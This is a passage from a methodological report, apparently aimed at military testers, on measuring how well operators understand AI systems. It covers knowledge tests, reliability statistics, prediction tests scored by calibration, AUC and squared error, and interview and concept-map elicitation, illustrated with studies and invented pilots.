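Another problem is that percentages depend on the mix of questions. If the test had 10 capabilities and 30 limitations, and both operators kept the same habits, Adams would score about 53 percent and Brooks about 78 percent, but their *d′* and *c* would stay the same. For *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Huang, Yan and He (2023) surveyed 287 drivers in China using 49 statements, 34 of them true. A driver who agreed with every statement would have scored 69 percent.

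Drivers who rated themselves as more familiar with the systems gave more right answers. When the researchers treated the answers as plain agreement or disagreement, familiarity was associated with a greater readiness to agree but not with higher sensitivity. A second analysis, which took account of how strongly drivers agreed, did link familiarity to sensitivity. Readiness to agree therefore seems to explain some of the higher scores, but may not explain all of the difference.

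Huang and colleagues counted agreement as a "yes" whether the statement described a true capability or a true limitation, such as trouble in heavy rain. Their *c* therefore measures willingness to agree, and a driver with a very negative *c* might be agreeing that the system has many faults. To measure overestimation, testers have to recode every answer as "it can" or "it can't".

Tests should also be compared with care because *d′* and *c* depend on how tempting the false items are. A test full of obviously false items, such as "the lane-keeping system can refuel the car", would give everybody a high *d′*. Huang and He (2023) argue that the two measures allow comparisons across studies because they don't depend on the mix of true and false items, but the false items would also need to be similarly tempting.

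### What drivers know about their cars

DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed American and Canadian drivers about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and lane-keeping assistance, which helps steer. They drew 51 questions on cruise control and 38 on lane keeping from earlier questionnaires and owner's manuals. They surveyed 102 people whose cars had at least one of the systems and 262 who had never used either.

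The drivers answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and rated their confidence in each yes or no from 1 to 7. For one score, the researchers added the confidence rating for each right answer, subtracted it for each wrong answer and counted "I don't know" as zero. They then converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Average scores were between 53 and 56 percent, while a driver who answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 50 percent.

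Owners and non-owners were about equally sensitive. DeGuzman and Donmez used the confidence ratings to calculate the probability that a driver rates a randomly chosen real capability closer to "it can" than a randomly chosen false one. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect knowledge. For cruise control it averaged 0.62 for owners and 0.59 for non-owners, and for lane keeping it averaged 0.64 for both groups. Under the usual assumptions, 0.62 is equivalent to a *d′* of about 0.4, less than half that of Adams or Brooks.

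The groups did differ in bias. For cruise control, the average *c* was −0.10 among owners and +0.10 among non-owners, and for lane keeping it was −0.27 and −0.05. Owners knew no more about what the systems could do, but they were more inclined to believe the systems were capable. Both groups overestimated the systems more often than they underestimated them. On questions where an error meant expecting too much, they got 39 to 45 percent wrong, and on questions where it meant expecting too little, they got less than 25 percent wrong. More than a third of each group thought that lane keeping would make evasive steering maneuvers. Average confidence in wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7.

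The survey doesn't show that owning such a car makes people overoptimistic, since optimists may be more likely to buy one. The answer key was also weaker than a military tester should accept, because nobody tested the cars. The researchers relied on the manual for each owner's vehicle, and where the manual didn't mention a common limitation, they assumed the car had it. A few of the "overestimates" may therefore have been correct observations by people who drove the cars every day.

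Still, the result suggests that months of use may teach operators very little about a system's limits while making them more inclined to answer "it can". A percentage score might not show this change at all.

### Reliability and difficulty

A test is reliable if a person would get about the same score on another set of similar questions. For questions marked right or wrong, testers often estimate this with a formula called KR-20:

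*r* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*s*²)

Here *k* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the share of people who got question *i* right, and *s* is the standard deviation of the total scores. The result is high when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a good result, 0.862, for a test of teachers' knowledge of AI.

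The typical error in one person's score is *s*√(1 − *r*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *r* is the test's reliability. On a 40-question test with a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.80, that error is about 2.2 questions. An operator who gets 30 right may have a "true" score from about 26 to 34. If the cut score, the lowest passing mark, is 28, that operator passes but may have a true score below the cut.

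A good test can have a low KR-20. If the training works and every pilot gets between 37 and 40 right, the scores vary little and KR-20 may be close to zero. KR-20 can also be high when the answer key is wrong, for example because it repeats a developer's false claims.

Item response theory describes each question separately. It places people and questions on one scale and gives the probability that a person of ability *θ* answers a question correctly. In its three-parameter form,

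*P*(*θ*) = *g* + (1 − *g*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker people, and *g* is the chance that someone who knows nothing gets it right. Take a question of average difficulty (*b* = 0) with *g* = 0.25. If *a* is 1.5, a weak operator at *θ* = −1 has a 39 percent chance of answering correctly and a strong one at *θ* = +1 has an 86 percent chance. If *a* is 0.4, the chances are 55 and 70 percent, and the question tells the testers much less.

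Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, used this model to build AICOS, a general test of knowledge about AI. They gave 107 candidate questions to 514 adults in Germany and kept 51, including some that had poor statistics at that stage, because no other question covered the same content. Testers of a single system should also be willing to keep a question with poor statistics if its content is important. If every pilot knows that the recognizer fails over forest, a question about it does not distinguish between pilots, but it should stay in the test because a pilot who gets it wrong could die.

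Most military systems will have too few operators for the full model. Markus and colleagues aimed for at least 500 people to get stable estimates. With 30 pilots, testers can check what share got each question right and whether the better pilots got it right more often, then reread any question with odd results. Bogart and colleagues did much the same with their Navy trainees.

### A test built for one tool

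Verheyden and colleagues are unusually open about how they built a test for FairAware, a dashboard that displays an overall score and four measures of whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups of candidates fairly. No validated questionnaire existed for such measures, so the researchers wrote their own and gave it to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. They also generated the candidate data and planted biases in it, so they knew what a user should find.

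The test had nine questions worth 12.5 points in total. Fact questions made up 16 percent of the marks, simulation 36 percent and free explanation 48 percent. The multiple-choice questions had at least four options plus "I don't know", and a pilot study helped the researchers avoid questions that were far too easy or too hard. In one explanation question, participants saw an overall fairness score of 78 percent and had to say what it meant and how the dashboard calculated it. They earned half a point for each of four ideas, including that a higher score is better and that the user's chosen weights affect the result, and lost half a point for incorrect information.

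Two researchers independently scored a tenth of the answers to check the marking. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.728. One researcher then marked the rest. Using one marker for most of the answers is reasonable for a study, but a military service that used such a test to decide who may operate a weapon would want two markers throughout.

Participants took the test after a tutorial and again after using the dashboard for an average of 17 minutes. The median score rose from 39.6 to 43.2 percent, a small but statistically significant gain. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group that took both tests without using the dashboard. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

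Some of the low marks came from caution. Two participants lost points because they held back on some questions, though they gave insightful answers to others. One wrote of being "not sure how to" complete a task. A single percentage doesn't distinguish such people from those who gave confident but nonsensical answers. For operators, it would be better to report wrong answers and "I don't know" separately, because an operator who recognizes a gap in her knowledge can ask someone.

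### General AI literacy tests

Most published tests cover AI in general. AICOS covers six areas: understanding AI, applying it, detecting whether a product uses it, creating it, ethics, and generative AI. Its scores correlated at 0.58 with questions from two other tests (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and people with a computer science background scored higher. A later short version has 12 questions, and the median German-speaking adult gets 8 right, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of 24 studies. GLAT, a 20-question test for university students, focuses on generative AI.

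Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise AI agents. These skills include giving an agent no more access than its task requires, noticing when its plan no longer fits the facts, and checking that it did what it reported doing. One person did the classifying, so others might classify differently, but the gap is serious for staff officers who hand work to agents.

Organizations often ask people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it, which is easier, but the ratings usually have little to do with what people know. Markus and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between AICOS scores and self-rated literacy. Verí combined that result with two others and got 0.055, with a 95 percent interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, because all three studies came from one research program and used versions of the same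 self-rating questionnaire, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics.

Other researchers have also found that self-rated knowledge is only weakly related to tested knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 288 teachers in Taiwan, 12 correlations between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored low, while another 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. When the researchers analyzed teachers with and without previous AI literacy education separately, they found a group that overestimated its knowledge only among those with previous education. Among participants who had just used a tool called FairAware, the correlation between self-rated and tested understanding of the tool was 0.26. Their self-rated understanding correlated more strongly, at 0.51, with how familiar they already were with fairness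 measures.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports the opposite. Knowledge workers' ratings of their own knowledge correlated with their test scores at 0.71 for machine learning and 0.60 for language models. This may be because the participants ranged from novices to advanced learners, and people at the extremes can judge their own level fairly easily. Covering the same subject probably isn't enough to make ratings and test scores agree, since Zhang and colleagues built both measures on the same framework and still found little agreement. Operators who have just finished the same course are likely to be much more alike than those knowledge workers, so their self-ratings are probably a poor way to identify those who misunderstood it.

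Objective tests of general AI literacy also have problems in military training. Bogart and colleagues began with an existing test and found that parts of it were out of date. One question assumed that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another assumed that they are better at understanding irony. They dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones for their second group of 13 trainees. Scores on the revised test still didn't rise significantly after the training, although scores on short quizzes about the course material did.

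A set of scenario questions looked more promising. In one, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, but many of the engineers' reports contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognize that the model may struggle to learn from such inconsistent labels. Scenario scores correlated at 0.70 with performance on a written exercise about an AI task, compared with 0.24 for the revised general test, and at 0.61 with success in training an image recognizer, compared with 0.43. The general test correlated more strongly with a third task, collecting and organizing images, at 0.51 compared with 0.39. All of these figures come from ten people, and the 95 percent interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The study supports trying scenario questions but can't establish that they work better.

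Even good scenarios of this kind don't test knowledge of one particular system. If a squadron replaces a recognizer that fails over forest with one that works there but fails over snow, the pilots' AI literacy stays the same, but several of their most important beliefs about the equipment become false.

A general test can still help a service find recruits who need basic lessons before they learn about a specific machine. It may also be a fair check of whether a course has produced the "literacy on the current AI frontier" that the White House memorandum calls for. But to find out whether a sailor understands the recognizer on her ship, the Navy will have to write questions about that recognizer.

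## Prediction tests: asking people to forecast the system's successes and failures

A pilot who knows that her recognizer does badly over forest may still have to judge how it will do over an orchard, in drizzle, at 200 meters. A prediction test measures how well she makes such judgments. Testers show her a case, she forecasts what the system will do or whether it will succeed, and they compare her forecast with what it did. Simulation questions in a knowledge test are similar, but someone has to work out the correct answer to each one. In a prediction test, the correct answer is whatever the system did, so testers can use as many cases as the pilot is willing to judge.

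### Setting up the cases

The test should include cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong, and some of each should be close to the boundary between them. If every picture shows either a tank on a runway or a truck under dense canopy, anyone who has heard that trees are a problem can predict every result. Testers run the system on each case beforehand, several times if its answers vary. They then give the pilot the information she would have before the system responded, such as the terrain, the light and her height, but not the output. If she could see that the recognizer had drawn a box around a bush, she would know it had made a mistake even if she had never expected one. Spotting such mistakes is useful, but a commander choosing tomorrow's route has to decide before there is any output to inspect.

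Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out four design rules that are still sound. People should not learn from the cases they will later forecast. Testers should measure how well people forecast before any lesson or explanation, so they have a baseline for the later score. The test should include as many cases the system gets right as cases it gets wrong. Finally, people should have to forecast every case, so they can't skip the hard ones.

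Because human test-takers cost money, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. *ConSim* (2025) had a language model read a description of the task, study examples of another model's behavior and then predict its outputs on new examples. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such stand-ins can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. A military tester might still use one to catch badly worded instructions, but its score is not evidence of what a pilot believes.

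### Forecasting the output and forecasting success

The pilot can forecast either what the system will output ("it will label the bus an armored carrier") or whether the output will be right ("it will get this one wrong"). Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of forecast in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a program that answered questions about pictures. They recruited 280 online workers, who each practiced on 50 pictures and then made forecasts for another 50.

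Forecasting the program's output was much harder. Workers who got no feedback during practice predicted its exact answer 21 percent of the time, less than the 31 percent they would have reached by always giving the program's most common answer to the question. Workers who saw the program's real answer after each practice forecast reached 51 percent. They had learned some of its patterns, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

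Forecasting a system's outputs reveals more about a person's mental model than forecasting whether it will succeed, but people can score well without understanding the system. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time, an operator who correctly names the vehicle in each picture will predict 95 percent of its outputs while knowing nothing about the classifier. Hase and Bansal therefore wanted equal numbers of right and wrong cases. For a commander, forecasting success is usually enough, because the choice of route rarely depends on what the recognizer will mistake a bus for.

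Nobody can forecast a language model's reply word for word, so testers have to ask about a property of the reply, such as whether it will acknowledge that a document doesn't contain the answer. *Neural Transparency* (2025) asked people to predict a chatbot's traits, including empathy, from the instructions they had given it. Participants overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. However, the study scored their predictions against measurements of the model's internal activity, whereas a staff officer needs to predict what the model will write.

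A correct forecast can also come from a wrong mental model. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying how it worked. The participants practiced with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Eight percent of them got at least 80 percent right while describing a rule that bore little or no resemblance to the real one. For example, some who saw a feed ranked only by likes thought it also used views and retweets. Their forecasts were still correct because popular posts tend to have plenty of all three.

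A pilot could predict a recognizer's failures correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose the recognizer fails over trees, but she believes it fails against green backgrounds. She will correctly forecast its failures over summer woods, but then distrust it over a meadow and trust it over the same woods in October. Testers can catch this with what Hase and Bansal call counterfactual simulation. They show her a scene and the recognizer's response, change one thing, and ask what the recognizer will do now. Turning the leaves brown would show whether she attributes the failures to the color or to the trees.

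Popowski and colleagues also found that some systems are hard for almost everyone to predict. Average accuracy was 85 percent for algorithms that followed a single familiar idea in the way people expected, such as ranking posts by likes or toxicity. For the rest, it was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Complexity did not explain the difference, since people did well with some algorithms that ran on large neural networks and badly with one that only counted first-person pronouns. If a whole squadron does badly on a prediction test, replacing the recognizer may therefore help more than further training.

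### Calibration, discrimination and squared error

Forecasts are most informative as probabilities. Suppose a recognizer finds 95 percent of vehicles over open ground and 60 percent over forest, and a test has equal numbers of cases from each. Clarke expects it to find 80 percent in both conditions. Davis expects 90 percent over open ground and 55 percent over forest. The true average is 77.5 percent, so Clarke's average forecast is off by 2.5 points and Davis's, at 72.5 percent, is off by 5. Although Clarke's average is closer, Clarke would fly over forest with the same confidence as over open ground, where the recognizer finds far more vehicles.

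To measure calibration, the match between expected and observed success rates, testers sort the forecasts into groups of similar size, say those between 70 and 80 percent, those between 80 and 90, and so on. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) × |*fₘ* − *aₘ*|

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *nₘ* the number in group *m*, *fₘ* the average forecast in that group and *aₘ* the share of those cases that the system got right. Zero is perfect.

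Discrimination is the ability to tell cases the system will get right from cases it will get wrong. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure:

AUC = (1/(*N*₊*N*₋)) × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *I*(*fᵢ* > *fⱼ*)

Here *i* runs over the *N*₊ successes and *j* over the *N*₋ failures. *I* is 1 when the success got the higher forecast, 0 when it got the lower one and, by the usual convention, one half for a tie. The result is the same kind of probability as in the survey of American and Canadian drivers, and 0.5 again means guessing.

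Mean squared error is sensitive to both qualities:

MSE = (1/*N*) × Σ (*fᵢ* − *pᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the system's measured success rate on cases of that kind. For Clarke this is (0.15² + 0.20²)/2, or about 0.031. For Davis it is (0.05² + 0.05²)/2, or 0.0025.

| | Open ground | Forest | Calibration error | AUC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 95% | 60% | | | |
| Clarke | 80% | 80% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
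| Davis | 90% | 55% | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.0025 |

Calibration error alone ranks Clarke above Davis. Clarke's forecasts are all the same, so they fall into one group, where the errors for field and forest nearly cancel. Almost all of Clarke's squared error (0.0306 of the 0.0313) comes from failing to distinguish field from forest.

AUC can mislead in the other direction. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a pilot who expected 30 percent over open ground and 10 percent over forest would have the same AUC as Davis, but would ignore a recognizer that works well over open ground. Davis's 0.75 is the highest AUC anyone can reach from terrain alone in this example, because the recognizer sometimes fails over open ground and often succeeds over forest.

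Squared error also rewards honest forecasts. A pilot who believes the chance of success is 80 percent gets the best expected score by saying 80. If testers used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead, she would do best to say 100.

Testers who lack a measured rate for each kind of case can replace *pᵢ* with the outcome, counting 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, which gives the Brier score. Chance then affects everyone's score, because a recognizer with a 60 percent success rate will either find the vehicle or not, and no forecast can remove that uncertainty. In the example, the expected scores rise to 0.175 for Clarke and 0.146 for Davis. On a test of 40 single cases, half over forest, Clarke would beat or tie Davis about one time in six. Scoring forecasts against rates from the answer key is much better, although those rates have their own margins of error.

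### What people expect of an AI teammate

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either an AI system or another person, without seeing the teammate's answers. Two thirds of the workers then learned both real scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar accuracy on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for AI and human teammates came from what participants expected of machines.

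Without feedback, participants expected an AI teammate to outscore them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and a human teammate by 0.8. Feedback changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the sixteenth set, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

Kelly and colleagues then used item response theory, which AICOS uses to measure what people know, to model what people believe about a teammate's abilities. In the simpler model, a participant's estimate depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is the ability the participant attributes to the teammate and *d* is how hard the participant thinks a set of questions was for that teammate. A second model, which lets *a* differ by topic, predicted held-out estimates better, so participants did notice that their teammates had strengths and weaknesses.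 But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after seeing scores that contradicted this, and their estimates never varied as much across topics as the teammates' actual performance did.

The same comparison could measure boundary awareness across a squadron, with terrain in place of topics. If the one-ability version explains the pilots' forecasts as well as the version with separate abilities for field, forest and snow, the pilots are behaving like Clarke. The AI systems in the study are long obsolete, and trivia players on a crowdwork site had little reason to study them. Still, a person who assumes that a machine has one general level of ability will carry confidence over from tasks where it is justified to tasks where it isn't. That is a natural mistake to make with a language model that is good at most things.

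### How people generalize from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from a language model's answer on one question to its likely performance on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after pairs, using questions from 79 tasks.

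Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed no beliefs, because few people revise their view of a model's arithmetic after watching it answer a question about a sitcom. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and trained a small language model to predict when a change would occur. Its predictions suggest that mistakes change beliefs more often than successes do. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

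To find out whether such beliefs would lead people to use a model in the right places, Vafa and colleagues scored each belief with

*yf* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *f*)

where *f* is the believed chance of a right answer, *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the weight on the model's errors. This weight corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *f* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). This is the earlier threshold *k*/(*b* + *k*), with *α* as the loss from an error divided by the gain from a success.

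GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested (0.569) with a 50 percent threshold, but the worst (0.379) with a 99 percent threshold. The researchers think this happened because people who saw a capable model succeed became too confident about where else it would succeed. One of the older models, for instance, kept track of players swapping positions in a soccer match and then failed on a nearly identical problem.

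The reversal deserves some caution because all eight scores at the 99 percent threshold lay between 0.379 and 0.392 and were based on the small model's imitations of human beliefs. All eight models are also several generations old. The mechanism still seems sound, because a better system gives its users more successes to generalize from. The scoring formula would be a poor way to pay or grade operators because, unlike squared error, it gives the best expected result to someone who always answers 0 or 100 percent.

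### When people can see the answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants each read 40 questions with a language model's answers, most of them with an explanation, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants couldn't see.

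The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject weren't noticeably better at this either.

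Part of the problem was that the models' answers sounded equally sure whatever their internal confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording (such as "I am not sure") matched the model's confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. An operator's low score on such a test may therefore reflect the system's wording as much as the operator's understanding, and a blind forecast doesn't have this problem.

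A model's own confidence is an unreliable answer key for scoring operators' forecasts. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An operator who had noticed this pattern would lose marks for forecasts that allowed for it.

### Putting a price on mistakes: the speech translation study

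*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test in which people reveal their expectations by spending points. Each of 45 participants worked through 16 short French audio passages, with an English machine translation of every sentence and a multiple-choice question about the content. For each sentence, they could accept the translation or send it to a "professional", which replaced it with a correct one. A question-answering program then read the final English passage and chose an answer, so that participants couldn't score points by already knowing it.

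The researchers picked passages that the program understood when the English was correct. In 11 of the 16, errors in the machine translation made the program choose the wrong answer. The other five were translated well enough for it to answer correctly, so a participant who accepted every answer would have got 5 of 16 right, or 31 percent.

A right answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence sent away, and a wrong answer lost 6. The main measure was regret, the highest reward available on a passage minus the reward the participant got. These are the possible results for a four-sentence passage with one damaging error.

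| Sentences sent for retranslation | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty one | 9 | 0 |
| The faulty one and one other | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 |
| None, or only a sound one | −6 | 15 |

These amounts determine how suspicious a participant should be. If only one sentence looks doubtful, and the chance that it contains a damaging error is *q*, accepting it earns 12 − 18*q* on average, while sending it away earns 9. The participant therefore does better on average by sending it away whenever *q* is above one in six. The tester learns from this choice only whether the participant believes *q* is above or below one in six. But the choice also shows whether the participant can turn a belief into a sensible action, which a stated probability does not.

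Over the 16 passages, participants' average rewards and accuracy rose and their regret fell. People with intermediate or fluent French improved, but regret rose among those with basic French because they sent more and more sentences away. Incomplete or unnatural English was among the signs of error that participants learned to use most easily. They were worst at errors related to the topic, even though the system handled science better than sport and the researchers had told them that every passage would be about one or the other.

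The study also compared three displays, with 15 people using each. One group had only the audio and the translation, another also saw the system's transcript of the French, and the third saw suspected errors highlighted.

| Display | Questions right | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| With transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| With highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

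The group with highlights had the highest accuracy but the fewest points, because its members tended to send away whatever the software had marked. A test that counted only right answers would not have shown this. Similarly, a crew that sends a second aircraft to check every alert will make few mistakes while it has aircraft available.

Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts help people build better mental models, especially people with intermediate French, but the evidence is thin. The study split 45 people by display and fluency, which left four to seven in each group. Among intermediate speakers, the six people with transcripts scored 56.7 on average and the five without scored 30.0, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. Among fluent speakers, the five with transcripts scored lower on average (54.2) than the five without (71.0). One or two unusually careful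 participants could produce gaps of that size.

Fluent speakers scored higher (57.0, against 40.5 for intermediate and 38.5 for basic speakers), but this finding is partly circular. Because self-reported fluency is unreliable, the researchers moved some people up or down a group according to how closely their ratings of sample translations matched an automatic quality score. People who were good at judging translations were therefore more likely to be classed as fluent, and the test also measured how well people judged translations.

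It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning about the translation system. Participants could have earned more just by discovering that most passages contained a damaging error, which was a feature of the test. And because they could read each translation before deciding, the study measured their ability to notice bad output as well as to anticipate it. The pricing method is still worth copying for jobs where operators decide what to send for checking, but with prices based on the mission and many more participants.

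### Where prediction tests go wrong

Testing people on equal numbers of successes and failures can make them look overconfident when they are not. If a system is right 95 percent of the time in service but on only half the test cases, an operator who correctly expects 95 percent will look overconfident by 45 points. Steyvers and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because they spread their questions roughly evenly over levels of model confidence, although low-confidence questions were scarce in the full multiple-choice set. The models got only 50 to 63 percent of the chosen questions right, so some of the participants' overconfidence may have been a reasonable estimate of how the models usually perform.

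Testers can correct for this by weighting the cases to match the mix in service. In the 95 percent example, each success would count 1.9 times and each failure 0.1 times. AUC doesn't need this correction, because it compares successes with failures regardless of how many there are of each. It still depends on how difficult the cases are, so two squadrons' AUCs are comparable only if their tests used similar cases.

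An unbalanced test has the opposite fault, which is that people can do well by guessing from the base rate, the system's overall rate of success. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, always forecasting success would have been right 58.3 percent of the time. Workers without feedback were right 62.7 percent of the time, which sounds respectable until one subtracts the part that required no thought. Testers can report a skill score instead:

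skill = 1 − MSE/MSE₀

where MSE₀ is the error of someone who forecasts the overall average every time. In the earlier example MSE₀ is 0.0306, which gives Davis a skill of 0.92. Clarke's is −0.02, slightly worse than knowing the average and nothing else.

People also learn during the test. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, feedback raised workers' accuracy at forecasting success by 13 points after only 50 practice pictures. Prediction exercises are therefore a promising way to train operators, but a tester who gives feedback during an examination measures both what the operator already knew and how fast she learns. Testers should hold feedback until the end, then retire the cases or at least keep them out of her next test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each worker take part only once for this reason.

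Rare failures are the hardest problem. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of containing even one failure, and testers would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 percent chance. Few operators will make 3,000 forecasts. Squared error also barely penalizes misjudging a rare failure rate. A commander who thinks this system fails once in 100 cases overestimates the failure rate tenfold, but the squared error is only 0.00008, a tiny fraction of Clarke's.

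Asking for a count works better. If testers ask, "Out of 10,000 alerts, how many will be false?" and one commander answers 100 while another answers 10, they can tell which is right, provided they have results from enough trials. Testers can also take failures found by adversarial search, pair each with a similar scene that the system handles correctly, and ask which of the two the system will get wrong. This measures whether an operator can recognize dangerous conditions, but not whether she knows how often they occur. Neither method helps with failures that nobody has found yet, because testers can't include them in a test.

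## Interviews, diagrams and sorting tasks that draw out a mental model

Suppose two pilots, Evans and Foster, both say that an empty display over forest means there are no vehicles below. A test would mark both answers wrong, but the pilots have different reasons for them. Evans thinks the recognizer detects engine heat through the leaves, but it uses an ordinary daylight camera. Foster knows about the camera and that branches block its view, but she thinks a warning light comes on whenever this happens. The light actually signals only electrical faults.

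A lesson about cameras would correct Evans's belief but not Foster's. Their beliefs will also lead to different mistakes in other situations. Evans will expect the recognizer to work at night, and Foster will trust an empty display when mud covers the lens.

Elicitation can reveal such beliefs. In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) point out that counting correct predictions doesn't show which errors in a person's mental model caused the wrong ones. A mental model can lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or connect the right things in the wrong way. Evans's model includes heat, which plays no part in how the recognizer works. Foster's model has all the right parts but connects the warning light to the wrong one.

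### Thinking aloud and interviews

In a think-aloud session, a pilot says whatever comes to mind while flying a simulated route. Researchers record her words and the display, transcribe the recording and split it into single statements. They then code the statements by sorting them into categories defined in a written guide, such as beliefs about what the recognizer detects or plans for coping when it fails. If Foster says "no light, so it can see", a coder has found her misconception. A commander can do the same exercise with a map, three possible routes and a test report, without using the recognizer.

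Talking while flying takes effort, though, and a pilot may fall silent when the flying gets difficult. Researchers can instead let her fly without talking, then play back a recording and ask what she was thinking at each point. But she may fill gaps in her memory with whatever sounds sensible.

In a structured interview, everyone gets the same main questions in the same order, which makes the answers easier to compare. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues suggest asking people to describe the system's main components or steps, then asking whether they can imagine circumstances in which it would give wrong answers or lead to bad decisions. The second question is directly about the capability boundary. Asking "why there?" as a follow-up would distinguish Evans from Foster.

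People asked about a system in general tend to repeat what the manual says, so some interviewers start from a real event. The psychologist Gary Klein helped develop the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer takes someone through an unusual incident several times. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, says its purpose is to find out how the person assessed the situation and made decisions. A pilot might be asked about a flight on which her copilot spotted a truck that the recognizer had missed. The interviewer could first establish what happened, then go through the incident again and ask what she had expected the display to show.

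### Drawings, concept maps and the expert's version

A tester can also ask people to draw how the system works. Evans might draw waves of heat rising from an engine to a sensor under the helicopter's nose. Researchers keep the drawing and record her explanation, because a box labeled "sensor" could be right or wrong depending on what she thinks the sensor picks up.

In a concept map, the participant writes concepts in boxes and joins them with labeled arrows, so that each link forms a short statement, such as "branches block the camera's view". If the tester supplies the concepts, the maps are easier to compare, but the list may give participants ideas they didn't have. Starting from a blank sheet avoids that problem, but the maps take longer to code because one pilot may write "canopy" where another writes "branches".

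The table below compares an expert's map with Foster's and with that of another invented pilot, Grant.

| Link | Expert | Foster | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches block the camera's view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netting blocks the camera's view | Yes | No | No |
| A blocked view causes missed vehicles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dusk lowers contrast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low contrast causes missed vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
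| A missed vehicle leaves the display empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ground with no vehicles leaves the display empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blocked view turns on the warning light | No | Yes | No |
| Fog blocks the camera's view | No | No | Yes |

A simple measure of similarity is

similarity = links in both maps / links in either map

Foster shares five links with the expert. The expert has two that she lacks, and she has one that the expert lacks, so her similarity is 5/8, or 0.625. Grant's is also 5/8.

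Hoffman and colleagues suggest another measure, the percentage of the expert's concepts, relations and statements that also appear in the user's explanation. For links, this gives both pilots 5/7, or 71 percent. It's a reasonable measure of completeness, but it ignores false additions, so a pilot who drew every possible link would score 100 percent.

Foster is in more danger than Grant, though neither number shows it, because her extra link is the false belief about the warning light. Grant's extra link is about fog, which does block a camera's view but which the expert forgot to include. Testers therefore have to read the links that don't match, and the score is mainly useful for deciding whose map to read first.

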